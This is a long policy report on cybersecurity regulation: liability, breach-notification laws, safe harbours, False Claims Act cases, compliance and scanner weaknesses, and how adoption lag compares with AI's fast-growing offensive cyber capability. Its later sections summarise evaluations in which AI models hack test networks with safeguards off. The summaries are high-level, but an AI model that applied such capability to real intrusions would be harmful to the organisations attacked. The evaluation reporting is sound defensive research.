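Regulators seldom have enough inspectors to find the organisations that neglect their duties. Liability gives part of that job to the people harmed by a breach, who can sue for damages. It also lets a government recover money from suppliers that lied about their security. Legislators don't have to list controls in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to work out which controls are worth buying.

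### When a firm would pay for the control

In a hypothetical example, a security control costs a firm $50,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2%. A breach would cost the firm $1 million and others $4 million. The control would save the firm an average of $20,000 a year (2% of $1 million), so the firm wouldn't buy it. If the firm had to compensate the others in full, a breach would cost it $5 million. The control would then save it an average of $100,000 a year, and the firm would buy it.

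Partial liability can be enough to change the firm's decision. The control pays for itself once a breach costs the firm $2.5 million, so the others would have to recover $1.5 million of their $4 million loss, or 37.5%. Several obstacles make even that share hard to recover.

Victims have to prove that a particular firm's breach caused their loss. In a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 56% of identity theft victims didn't know how the thief got their details. Payment records solved this problem for the chip-card liability shift. Victims whose data hasn't yet been misused may also struggle to convince a US court that they have suffered an injury.

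Software licences commonly exclude or cap the vendor's liability. A customer that pays $20,000 a year under a contract capped at one year's fees can recover no more than $20,000, even if the vendor's carelessness costs it $1 million. Insolvency also limits how much a firm can lose in a breach. If the firm in the example has only $1.5 million, the control never saves it more than $30,000 a year. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to adopt the control, unless the insurer charges more or refuses cover when the control is missing.

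Litigation also takes years, and the manager who declined the control may have left by the time a court awards damages. Suppose victims win 30% of cases and recover half of their losses when they win. On average they recover 15%, or $600,000, and the control saves the firm $32,000 a year, which is still too little for the firm to adopt it.

Firms can also respond to liability by preparing for a breach instead of preventing one. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Optimal security investment*, used the economics of accident law to model how firms choose between spending before a breach and spending after it. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that US companies held more cash after states passed laws requiring them to disclose breaches. The extra cash helps a company survive the cost of a breach but doesn't protect its customers' data.

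### Laws that make firms disclose a breach

Breach-notification laws like California's make liability possible, because victims can't sue over a breach they don't know about. They also impose costs on firms, such as letters and call centres. The laws should reduce harm, because customers who know about a breach can protect themselves and firms may improve security to avoid having to notify them.

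Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft reports to the FTC across states that adopted disclosure laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. In that draft, stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones, and the effect was clear a year after adoption but not after 18 months. The researchers suggest that people took precautions for a while and then began to ignore breach notification letters.

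The study describes this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but its data cover identity theft from every source. According to the draft, breaches caused at most 30% of known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, theft from breaches would have to fall by at least 19% to reduce the total by 5.7%. That seems a lot to expect, since fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

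Later work studied the laws' provisions separately. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of other states, weighted to match that state's trend before adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
| The duty to notify also covers encrypted data | About 10% lower |
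| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right for victims to sue | About 3–5% lower |
| Firms must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | About 5% higher |

Notifying a regulator may work better than letting victims sue because a regulator can investigate and doesn't have to prove a personal loss. The increase in the last row could be partly a measurement effect, since people who get a letter may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. Researchers who count breaches instead of thefts disagree about whether the laws reduce breaches. Those counts are hard to interpret because a law that forces firms to report breaches also raises the number on record.

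The result for encrypted data seems to conflict with an earlier study by Miller and Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, which found that hospitals encrypted more data where the law excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted files. An exemption can encourage encryption and still hide serious breaches, such as when an attacker steals the key along with the files. A law could keep the incentive by excusing only firms that can show the key was safe.

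The direct evidence on firms' security is the ten-day improvement in Californian companies' Apache server software. Murciano-Goroff found no clear improvement among firms using Microsoft's server software, but his records showed only major versions, so they would have missed small updates.

One reason for the weak response may be that disclosure costs firms little. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from its breach, yet its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. The Home Depot study by Hydari and colleagues also suggests that disclosure costs little, but its sales estimate is imprecise. Its sales data cover only debit card payments through one bank and are also consistent with a 15% fall at stores near a rival. Its count of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

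Firms might also break the disclosure law. When Romanosky and colleagues wrote their draft, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida. A firm that expected nobody to discover its breach could save money by not reporting it.

### Safe harbours for firms that follow a standard

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act instead rewards firms for good security. A firm that suffers a breach has a defence against claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures if it has and follows a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 standards. The law creates no new duty, so firms that ignore it face the same lawsuits as before.

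Other states have copied the idea with variations. Utah passed a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects firms only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Texas's 2025 law covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and lets the smallest qualify with simpler measures.

The earlier example shows when a safe harbour can work. The table gives the firm's average yearly cost, on the assumption that the safe harbour removes all liability to others. The cost includes $50,000 for the control if the firm has it.

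| | Without the control | With the control, no safe harbour | With the control and a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recover everything | $200,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 |
| Victims recover 15% | $64,000 | $82,000 | $70,000 |

If victims recover all their losses, the firm buys the control even without a safe harbour, which only makes the choice easier. If they recover 15%, the safe harbour brings the cost of the control closer to the cost of going without. The firm still doesn't buy it, because it doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit and so gains little from protection against one.

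A real safe harbour is worth less than the one in the table. Ohio's defence covers tort claims, which are claims for harm outside a contract, and the firm has to prove in court that it qualifies, which means paying lawyers and keeping good records. The defence can also leave victims with no compensation from a firm whose programme met the standard but failed to protect them.

Evidence that these laws changed firms' security is limited. Researchers could compare server software in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018, as Murciano-Goroff did for California.

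### Penalising false assurances to the government

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its loss from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, plus a penalty for each claim, even if no security breach has occurred. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so an employee who knows that a security report is false has a reason to reveal it.

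LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 under NIST SP 800-171. A government audit in 2024 found that its score was actually negative, which is possible because each missing control can subtract up to five points, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department announced that the company had agreed to pay $507,144 (*Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims*). The settlement came five years after the alleged failures began in May 2021, according to The Washington Times (2026).

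Large companies face liability too. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2 million over allegations about one business unit. In another case, a contractor learned that its score was −142 but didn't correct the record for nearly a year, until after a federal subpoena. Its settlement was one of nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, totaling more than $52 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*.

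Record totals don't mean that the average false score is expensive. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) puts the year's total for all kinds of fraud at more than $6.8 billion, so cybersecurity made up less than 1%. The cybersecurity cases are also few compared with the number of contractors. Spread over the 118,000 companies that CMMC Level 2 would have covered, $52 million comes to about $440 each. If only a tenth of those companies misstated their security, they would face an average penalty of about $4,400 a year, far less than many controls cost. Legal fees and the risk of losing future contracts add to these costs, and a company with an unhappy IT manager is more likely to be caught.

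The Act also penalizes false statements about security rather than weak security itself. A contractor that truthfully reports a negative score has made no false claim, and it will improve its security only if the buyer insists. Because outside CMMC assessments are suspended, the government relies more on contractors to report their security truthfully.

### Making software producers pay

Most liability for breaches falls on the organisation that attackers broke into, even if the flaw was in software it bought. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed moving some of this liability to software producers. The administration wanted Congress to stop producers with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts, and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Producers that followed secure development practices would get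 a safe harbour from liability.

Supporters of liability argued that a producer can fix a flaw once for every customer, while customers usually can't inspect the code and have little power to negotiate the licence. Opponents in the software industry answered that all complex software has flaws, so courts would struggle to decide which ones a careful producer should have prevented. They also feared higher prices and slower innovation. A large company can pay for lawyers and insurance more easily than a start-up, so liability might protect the biggest producers from competition.

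The administration consulted legal scholars on how to define the standard of care, but Congress had passed no such law when President Biden left office in January 2025. The attestation form for federal software suppliers, a much milder measure, has since been dropped too.

The EU has gone further by treating software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Failing to supply a security update can make a product defective, and the producer is no less liable to the victim if a hacker exploited the flaw.

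The directive also deals with two of the obstacles in the earlier example. Producers can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

But the directive covers only some of the harm from cyberattacks. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and the destruction of personal files, but businesses can't claim at all. If attackers exploit a flaw in a storage device and wipe a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, while a shop that loses its sales records to the same flaw does not. Nor does the directive compensate people merely because their data was leaked. It therefore gives makers of medical devices and home products a stronger incentive to secure their products than it gives makers of office software.

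Open-source developers, who publish code that anyone can use and change, objected for a different reason. Many are volunteers who don't know who uses their work and earn nothing from it that could pay for damages. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports a widely used programming language, warned that early drafts of EU rules could make developers of free components responsible for what companies built with them. The final directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such code into its own product is liable for the result. The US strategy had also said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer. Disputes are still likely over developers who give code away but sell support for it.

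### When fear of lawsuits hides the cause

Liability can also stop organisations from learning how a breach happened. Breached companies increasingly call a lawyer before a security firm or their insurer, and the lawyer coordinates the response, according to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine*. In the US, attorney-client privilege keeps legal advice confidential, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings out of court.

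A frank report on what went wrong could be the plaintiffs' best evidence, so lawyers limit and shape what employees and outside investigators write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, concluded that this often harms the long-term security of both clients and society.

The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, an article from a professional body for risk managers, notes that lawyers also influence routine risk assessments to avoid leaving a paper trail for plaintiffs to find. A company may therefore avoid recording weaknesses both before and after an attack.

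The study draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. These interviews can show how lawyers suppress information, but not how many investigations this harms. Still, the incentive to suppress information is clear, and it grows with the damages at stake. Without a written report of the causes, a security team may leave some of them unfixed, and insurers and other companies can't learn from the investigation.

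Lawmakers could require a breached company to give a technical report to a regulator and bar plaintiffs from using that report in a damages claim. US law similarly bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits over damages. The protection would make some victims' cases harder to prove, so it should cover only the investigators' analysis and leave the underlying logs and emails available to the court.

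## Checking whether compliant organisations are secure

Attackers can break into an organisation that has met every rule it is under. This happens because of four gaps, each with its own signs:

- **The standard omits the attack.** Compliant organisations keep suffering the same kind of breach. Fake invoices, for example, get past the Cyber Essentials controls.
- **The scope omits the system.** The attacker gets in through a computer, supplier or contract that the rule doesn't cover.
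- **The assessment misses the failure.** A more thorough check around the same date gives a worse result.
- **The control lapses.** The organisation passes its assessment but fails a similar check months later.

A regulator needs to know whether organisations are lapsing between audits or the standard doesn't cover a common attack, because more frequent audits can catch only the lapses.

### Weaknesses in the standards

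*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for security problems that could remain at an organisation that followed a standard exactly. Six researchers read three US standards line by line, with at least three people on each. They logged every rule that could lead to insecure practice and dropped those they couldn't agree on. Outside experts then checked 49 of the 148 problems. The experts confirmed a problem if they had seen it cause security concerns, and called it plausible if they hadn't seen this but thought it could happen elsewhere.

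| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS 3.2) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (one part of the rules) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 73% of the problems they checked, but almost all of these were in two of the standards. The grid expert had helped write the grid rules, which may have made him more forgiving. He also pointed out that other parts of those rules, which the researchers had deliberately ignored, reduce some of the risks. Only four experts took part, and they mostly saw the riskiest problems, so experts might confirm a smaller share of the 99 problems that weren't checked.

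Some rules made security worse. The tax standard required regular password changes, which encourage people to write their passwords down. The card standard imposed extra checks on companies that used automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, so a company could make its audit easier by not using such monitoring. Other rules required too little. The card standard set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. The grid standard required only 90 days of logs, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for years.

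The study also found that the card standard applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else. An attacker could start in the unprotected part and try to move into the protected one. When the researchers reported this, they learned that the draft of version 4 already extended the rules to the whole network. The tax authority sent only automated replies to their nine attempts to contact it over three months.

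A rule's start date can also leave existing contracts unchecked. In late 2020 DoD told its contracting officers to verify contractors' security. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* notes that this covered only contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020. A five-year contract signed a month earlier could run until 2025 without this check.

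### Testing the scanners

Most online merchants use a questionnaire and a quarterly scan to show that they comply with the card standard. To test these scans, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and asked six scanning services to certify it. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the shop should have had to fix 26 of those to pass. The other six flaws were in how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which no scan can check from outside.

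For each of the six services, the researchers scanned the shop with every flaw in place, fixed only what the service required, and scanned it again until it passed. The payment card council had approved four of the services.

| Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
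| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The $495 service used the same scanning system as the $2,995 one, so its results were identical.

All six services certified a shop that let customers send sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None found the two planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through a login form. These flaws are hard to detect from outside, and the services' traffic showed that they had tried. But every service did notice that the database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, and only two made the shop close it. The merchant chooses and pays the scanning service, so a strict service may fear losing customers.

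The researchers then wrote a scanner limited to 17 tests that wouldn't disrupt a live site, and ran it on 1,203 websites that take card payments. Of these sites, 94% broke at least one rule and 86% had a flaw for which they should have lost their certificate.

The 86% figure overstates how dangerous the sites were. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a failure to check whether scripts loaded from other companies had changed, which the researchers rated as medium severity. High-severity flaws were less common: 14% of sites didn't redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 9% ran vulnerable remote-access software. The results for all high-severity flaws imply that between 14% and 28% of sites had at least one, depending on how many sites had more than one.

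Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. Some banks may not have read the reports. The data are from 2019, and version 4 of the card standard has since added rules on payment-page scripts.

### Scores that contractors give themselves

DoD's assessment team, DIBCAC (2020), describes three levels of confidence in a contractor's score under NIST SP 800-171. A self-assessment gives basic confidence. Confidence is medium if government assessors review the documents and discuss them with the contractor, and high only if they also watch employees demonstrate the controls. The maximum score is 110 at every level, so it is easy to measure any difference between a contractor's own score and the assessors'.

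Audits suggest that DoD was right to doubt self-assessments. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) came out a year and a half after the deadline for contractors to meet the 110 requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists the common failings as weak passwords and poor handling of MFA, software flaws and removable storage. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used the required controls.

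NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) says that auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. The audit found serious failings, but its sample was too small to estimate reliably how common they are across the industry.

The Navy contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 when its true score was negative. Enforcement cases like this probably exaggerate the typical error, because they tend to begin when somebody suspects a false claim. The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) has a similar bias because it draws partly on fraud investigations. DoD could get a fairer estimate by reassessing a random sample of contractors and publishing the new scores alongside the contractors' own. With a sample of 200, it could estimate the share with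 badly inflated scores to within about seven percentage points.

Many wrong scores are probably honest mistakes. In a 2026 study reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. The other 37% presumably thought they were ready too, and nearly all the contractors had paid for outside help. The first-time pass rate across the industry could be lower, because contractors that volunteer early are likely to be better prepared than the rest.

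### Target's certificate

In September 2013 auditors certified that the US retailer Target complied with the card standard, according to Stevens and colleagues. In November and December, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service report *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs at $248 million.

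The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) traced the attack to a small heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network. The attackers exploited the contractor's weak security to get into the network, and Target then failed to respond to automated warnings about the intrusion.

A yearly assessment is badly suited to preventing either failure. An assessor who inspects the retailer's card systems may learn little about a heating firm's computers. The assessor can confirm that monitoring software is running, but not that someone will act on an alert two months later. Target's certificate may therefore have been accurate on the day the auditors issued it. We can't tell from one breach how many others the standard prevented, but one is enough to show that customers and banks shouldn't treat a certificate as a guarantee.

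Announced audits also give organisations time to prepare. One payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies typically assign one or two full-time employees to fixing problems for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit by three inspectors. Grid operators often spend a year preparing for a one-week audit held every three years. Auditors then see the organisation at its best, which helps explain why so many of Verizon's customers failed a check between their yearly payment-card assessments.

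### Why averages mislead

An organisation may report that 95% of its entry points are protected, but an attacker needs only one that isn't. If it has ten, and each is independently protected with a probability of 95%, the chance that all ten are protected is:

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

To raise that to 95%, the organisation would have to protect each entry point with a probability of about 99.5%.

Gaps may instead cluster at a few careless organisations. If a regulator knows only that organisations protect 95% of their ten entry points on average, anywhere from 50% to 95% of organisations could have no gaps. The figure is 50% if the gaps are spread as widely as possible, so that half of the organisations have one gap each, and 95% if one organisation in 20 has no protection at all. The regulator should therefore ask how many organisations have at least one gap and where those gaps are.

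Attacks are less likely to succeed when controls work in layers. If an attacker has to defeat three independent controls, and each fails 5% of the time, all three fail together only about once in 8,000 attempts. A missing control is therefore much more serious when it would have been the only barrier to a system than when it would have been one of several, although both gaps lower the average by the same amount.

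### What compliance achieves

Despite these problems, compliance gives security managers a strong argument for money and staff. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had 10% of its employees working only on compliance. This shows how much effort organisations can put into meeting a standard, though people who spend months preparing paperwork have less time to fix systems.

The suspension of outside assessments for defence contractors is a small test of whether security budgets depend on the rule. In a Redspin survey reported by MeriTalk, about 20% of contractors had paused spending on certification and 3% had reduced it. For other kinds of security spending, between 75% and 84% reported no change. Most contractors therefore kept up their spending without the deadline, at least for a few months. Pressure from customers may have contributed, since only 11% of subcontractors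 said their prime contractors had paused the requirement.

A standard also sets a minimum level of security. The grid expert had audited some facilities that did what the rules required and nothing more. Their security would probably have been worse without the rules. For organisations like these, improving the standard is the surest way to improve security.

Compliance can also make organisations find out what they own. One British company discovered at least 500 outdated machines while getting Cyber Essentials certification. But an inventory is useful only if it is accurate. The tax standard required a list of authorised devices but didn't require anyone to compare it with the devices actually on the network. New York City went further and used a system that alerted its security team whenever a new device connected.

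The strongest evidence for compliance would be a lower breach rate among compliant organisations. UK organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims, but this may partly be because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Checking breached organisations for missing controls is even less reliable. In Verizon's 2023 data, about 86% of organisations lacked at least one required payment card security control, so even if compliance had no effect on breaches, investigators would find about 86% of breached organisations non-compliant.

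A better study would compare organisations that narrowly passed an assessment with those that narrowly failed, since the two groups should be similar in other ways. If 4% of the failing group and 2% of the passing group suffered a breach each year, researchers would need about 1,100 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to count breaches in the same way for both groups, because organisations with better monitoring discover more of their own breaches.

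### Choosing checks

No single check covers all four gaps, and the cheapest ones see the least.

| Check | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scanning | About $240 to $3,000 a year for one shop in 2019 | Systems inside the network and many flaws in a website's own code |
| Random audits | Skilled assessors, at about £15,000 or more for a reasonable assessment in the UK | Organisations outside the sample, and lapses after the visit |
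| Live tests of a control | Specialists' time and some risk of disruption | Attacks the testers don't try |
| Short reporting intervals | Setting up automatic reports and paying people to act on them | False data, and devices missing from the inventory |
| Penalties for false statements | Investigators and lawyers | Honest mistakes, and weak security that an organisation reports truthfully |

A regulator can afford to scan every organisation, but it should also test the scanners. The card council already makes scanning services pass a test before it approves them. The services know when they are taking that test, so the council could also send them disguised shops like the one Rahaman and colleagues built, and withdraw approval from services that certify shops with serious flaws.

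**Random audits** should come at short notice, to leave less time for last-minute repairs. Auditors also need to check enough systems. Suppose 10 of an organisation's 500 computers lack EDR. An auditor who checks 30 at random has only a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and would have to check about 130 to have a 95% chance. An automated search of all 500 is better if the organisation's tools allow it. Stevens and colleagues also recommended automated searches for card numbers stored in the wrong place. Software can easily recognise card numbers by their format.

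**Live tests** show whether a control works, not just whether an organisation has it. A tester can try to log in with a correct password but no second proof of identity, restore a backup, or set off a harmless alert and time the response. The alert test might have exposed Target's problem before criminals exploited it. It would also reveal that the insured company's EDR was still in learning mode and had never blocked an attack. Testers have to design these tests carefully because some could interrupt a working system.

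**Shorter reporting intervals** limit how long a lapse can go unnoticed. If a control fails at a random time, a perfect yearly check finds the failure after six months on average, and a monthly one after about two weeks. Automatic reports would also address DoD's objection to assessments at a single point in time, as long as auditors sometimes compare the reports with the actual systems.

**Penalties** can be smaller if the other checks are more likely to catch false scores. If a contractor saves $50,000 a year by giving a false score and has a 5% yearly chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1 million to make lying unprofitable. If better checks raise that chance to 20%, the penalty only has to exceed $250,000.

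Penalties can also discourage organisations from looking for problems. Grid operators face fines of up to $1 million a day for a violation, and can be fined even for problems they report themselves. The expert who helped write the rules told Stevens and colleagues that this encourages operators to do the minimum and keep quiet about what they find. He suggested ending fines for self-reported problems. A regulator could waive these fines if the operator fixes the problem by an agreed date, and keep the heaviest penalties for operators that knowingly give false answers.

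## Comparing the speed of the levers with the pace of AI progress

A rule that works well can still come too late if attackers improve faster than organisations comply. Microsoft took a few months to require MFA on Azure's administration websites, while the EU's payment law took more than seven years to go from proposal to widespread compliance. In seven years, AI systems could become far better at cyberattacks.

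### How long each lever takes

The table gives one example of each lever and divides its delay into drafting time, notice period and overrun.

| Lever and example | Drafting time | Notice period | Observed overrun | Who is reached | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: securing network equipment (BOD 16-02) | Up to 4 weeks | 45 days | Almost 2 years | US civilian agencies | Agencies' own reports |
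| Government-wide memorandum: logging (M-21-31) | 3 months | 2 years | After 33 months, 19 agencies had not shown full compliance | US civilian agencies | Agencies' reports and GAO audits |
| Procurement gate: FedRAMP's vulnerability rules | 10 months | 174 days | Too early to measure | Cloud providers that sell to US agencies | Assessors and automated evidence |
| Certification: Cyber Essentials version 3.3 | Unknown | 5 months | Up to 18 months, until old certificates expire | About 3% of UK businesses with employees | Reviewed questionnaire, plus tests at the higher level |
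| Card contract: US chip liability shift | Unknown | Over 3 years | 45 months to reach 80% of storefronts | Merchants that accept cards | Payment records |
| Platform rule: MFA on Azure's administration websites | Unknown | 2 months | Up to a year for customers that postponed | Azure administrators | The login system blocks access |
| Insurance condition: MFA | About 3 years | Up to a year | Unmeasured, but over a year at Hamilton | At most 47% of UK businesses | Forms, scans and checks after a claim |
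| Statute: EU payment authentication | 4 years 8 months | 18 months | 19 months, with 11% of online card payments still non-compliant | Payment firms and online merchants | Data that firms report to regulators |
| Liability: False Claims Act | None, as the law exists | None | 5 years from first alleged failure to settlement in one case | Federal contractors | Investigators and whistleblowers |

These are single cases, and the time adoption takes depends as much on the work involved as on the lever. Agencies patched critical flaws far faster under BOD 15-01 than they secured network equipment under BOD 16-02, although both directives had the same legal force. A short notice period is therefore a poor guide to when organisations will finish, particularly if they have to buy equipment.

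### How fast AI systems are getting better at attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long human experts would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

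Other groups get similar results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using data published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

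If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over *m* months. The next table applies this to a directive with 180 days' notice, like BOD 26-04, and to a two-year programme.

| Doubling time | Growth over 180 days | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 34 times |
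| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 2.7 times | 52 times |

By AISI's February estimate of the doubling time, the six-month directive spans about 1.3 doublings and the two-year programme about five. Small differences in the doubling time have little effect over six months but a large one over two years, so forecasts are least reliable for the slowest levers.

Later models exceeded the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months. It took about eight, from the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to May 2026, by which time AISI had seen Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview complete all six of its tasks rated at eight hours or more, every time. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them, so it doesn't know whether this is a new trend or a single jump. METR has similar trouble with tasks relevant to AI research.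 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities in this area are also becoming harder to measure.

Task length doesn't measure damage. A model that can complete tasks 34 times as long won't cause 34 times as many breaches, because damage also depends on who can use the model, how many targets are vulnerable and how quickly defenders react. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

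### A test on a hardened network

A newer AISI test comes closer to a real attack. It uses Zero Energy, a simulated company network with sensible protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A reasonable security assessment by people costs at least £15,000 in the UK, enough to pay for about a hundred such runs. At the lower price, attackers could try many more targets and defenders could test their own networks more often.

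The result has limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated endpoint protection but nobody to respond to alerts, and one of Windows' defences against password theft was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without breaking into the systems in front of them. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless considers the results a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, and more computing time or human help could improve the results.

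Access to these abilities is likely to spread. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. FedRAMP gave cloud providers 174 days, or nearly six months, which is shorter than the newer gap only if that gap is near the upper end of its range.

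### Less time to patch

Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. In 2018 they began an average of 63 days after a patch came out, according to Google's threat researchers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average moved to one day before the patch in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* says attackers routinely exploit flaws before the vendor has released a fix.

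Fast patching is still useful. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and very early attacks can pull it below zero. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days, but an organisation that patches within two weeks is protected against attacks on the second flaw. For the first, it needs controls that work without a patch, such as taking the system off the internet, separating it from the rest of the network and watching for intruders.

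The number of urgent patches is growing as well. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management products, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

Official advice is already stricter than the rules. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to patch within hours, not days, according to Help Net Security. The shortest deadline under CISA's BOD 26-04 is three days, and it was not yet binding when he wrote.

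### Whether AI can shorten the adoption lag

AI can exploit software flaws, but it can also find and fix them. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, organisers planted 70 flaws in software. Seven teams' AI systems found 54 (77%) and fixed 43, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. Several of the systems are now free to use.

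These tools mostly speed up the vendor's work, and customers still have to install the result. Take an invented company that needs 40 days to install a fix everywhere:

| Task | Days now | Days with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected systems | 5 | 1 |
| Test the fix | 10 | 3 |
| Wait until systems can go offline | 15 | 15 |
| Deal with computers that were missed or switched off | 10 | 10 |
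| Total | 40 | 29 |

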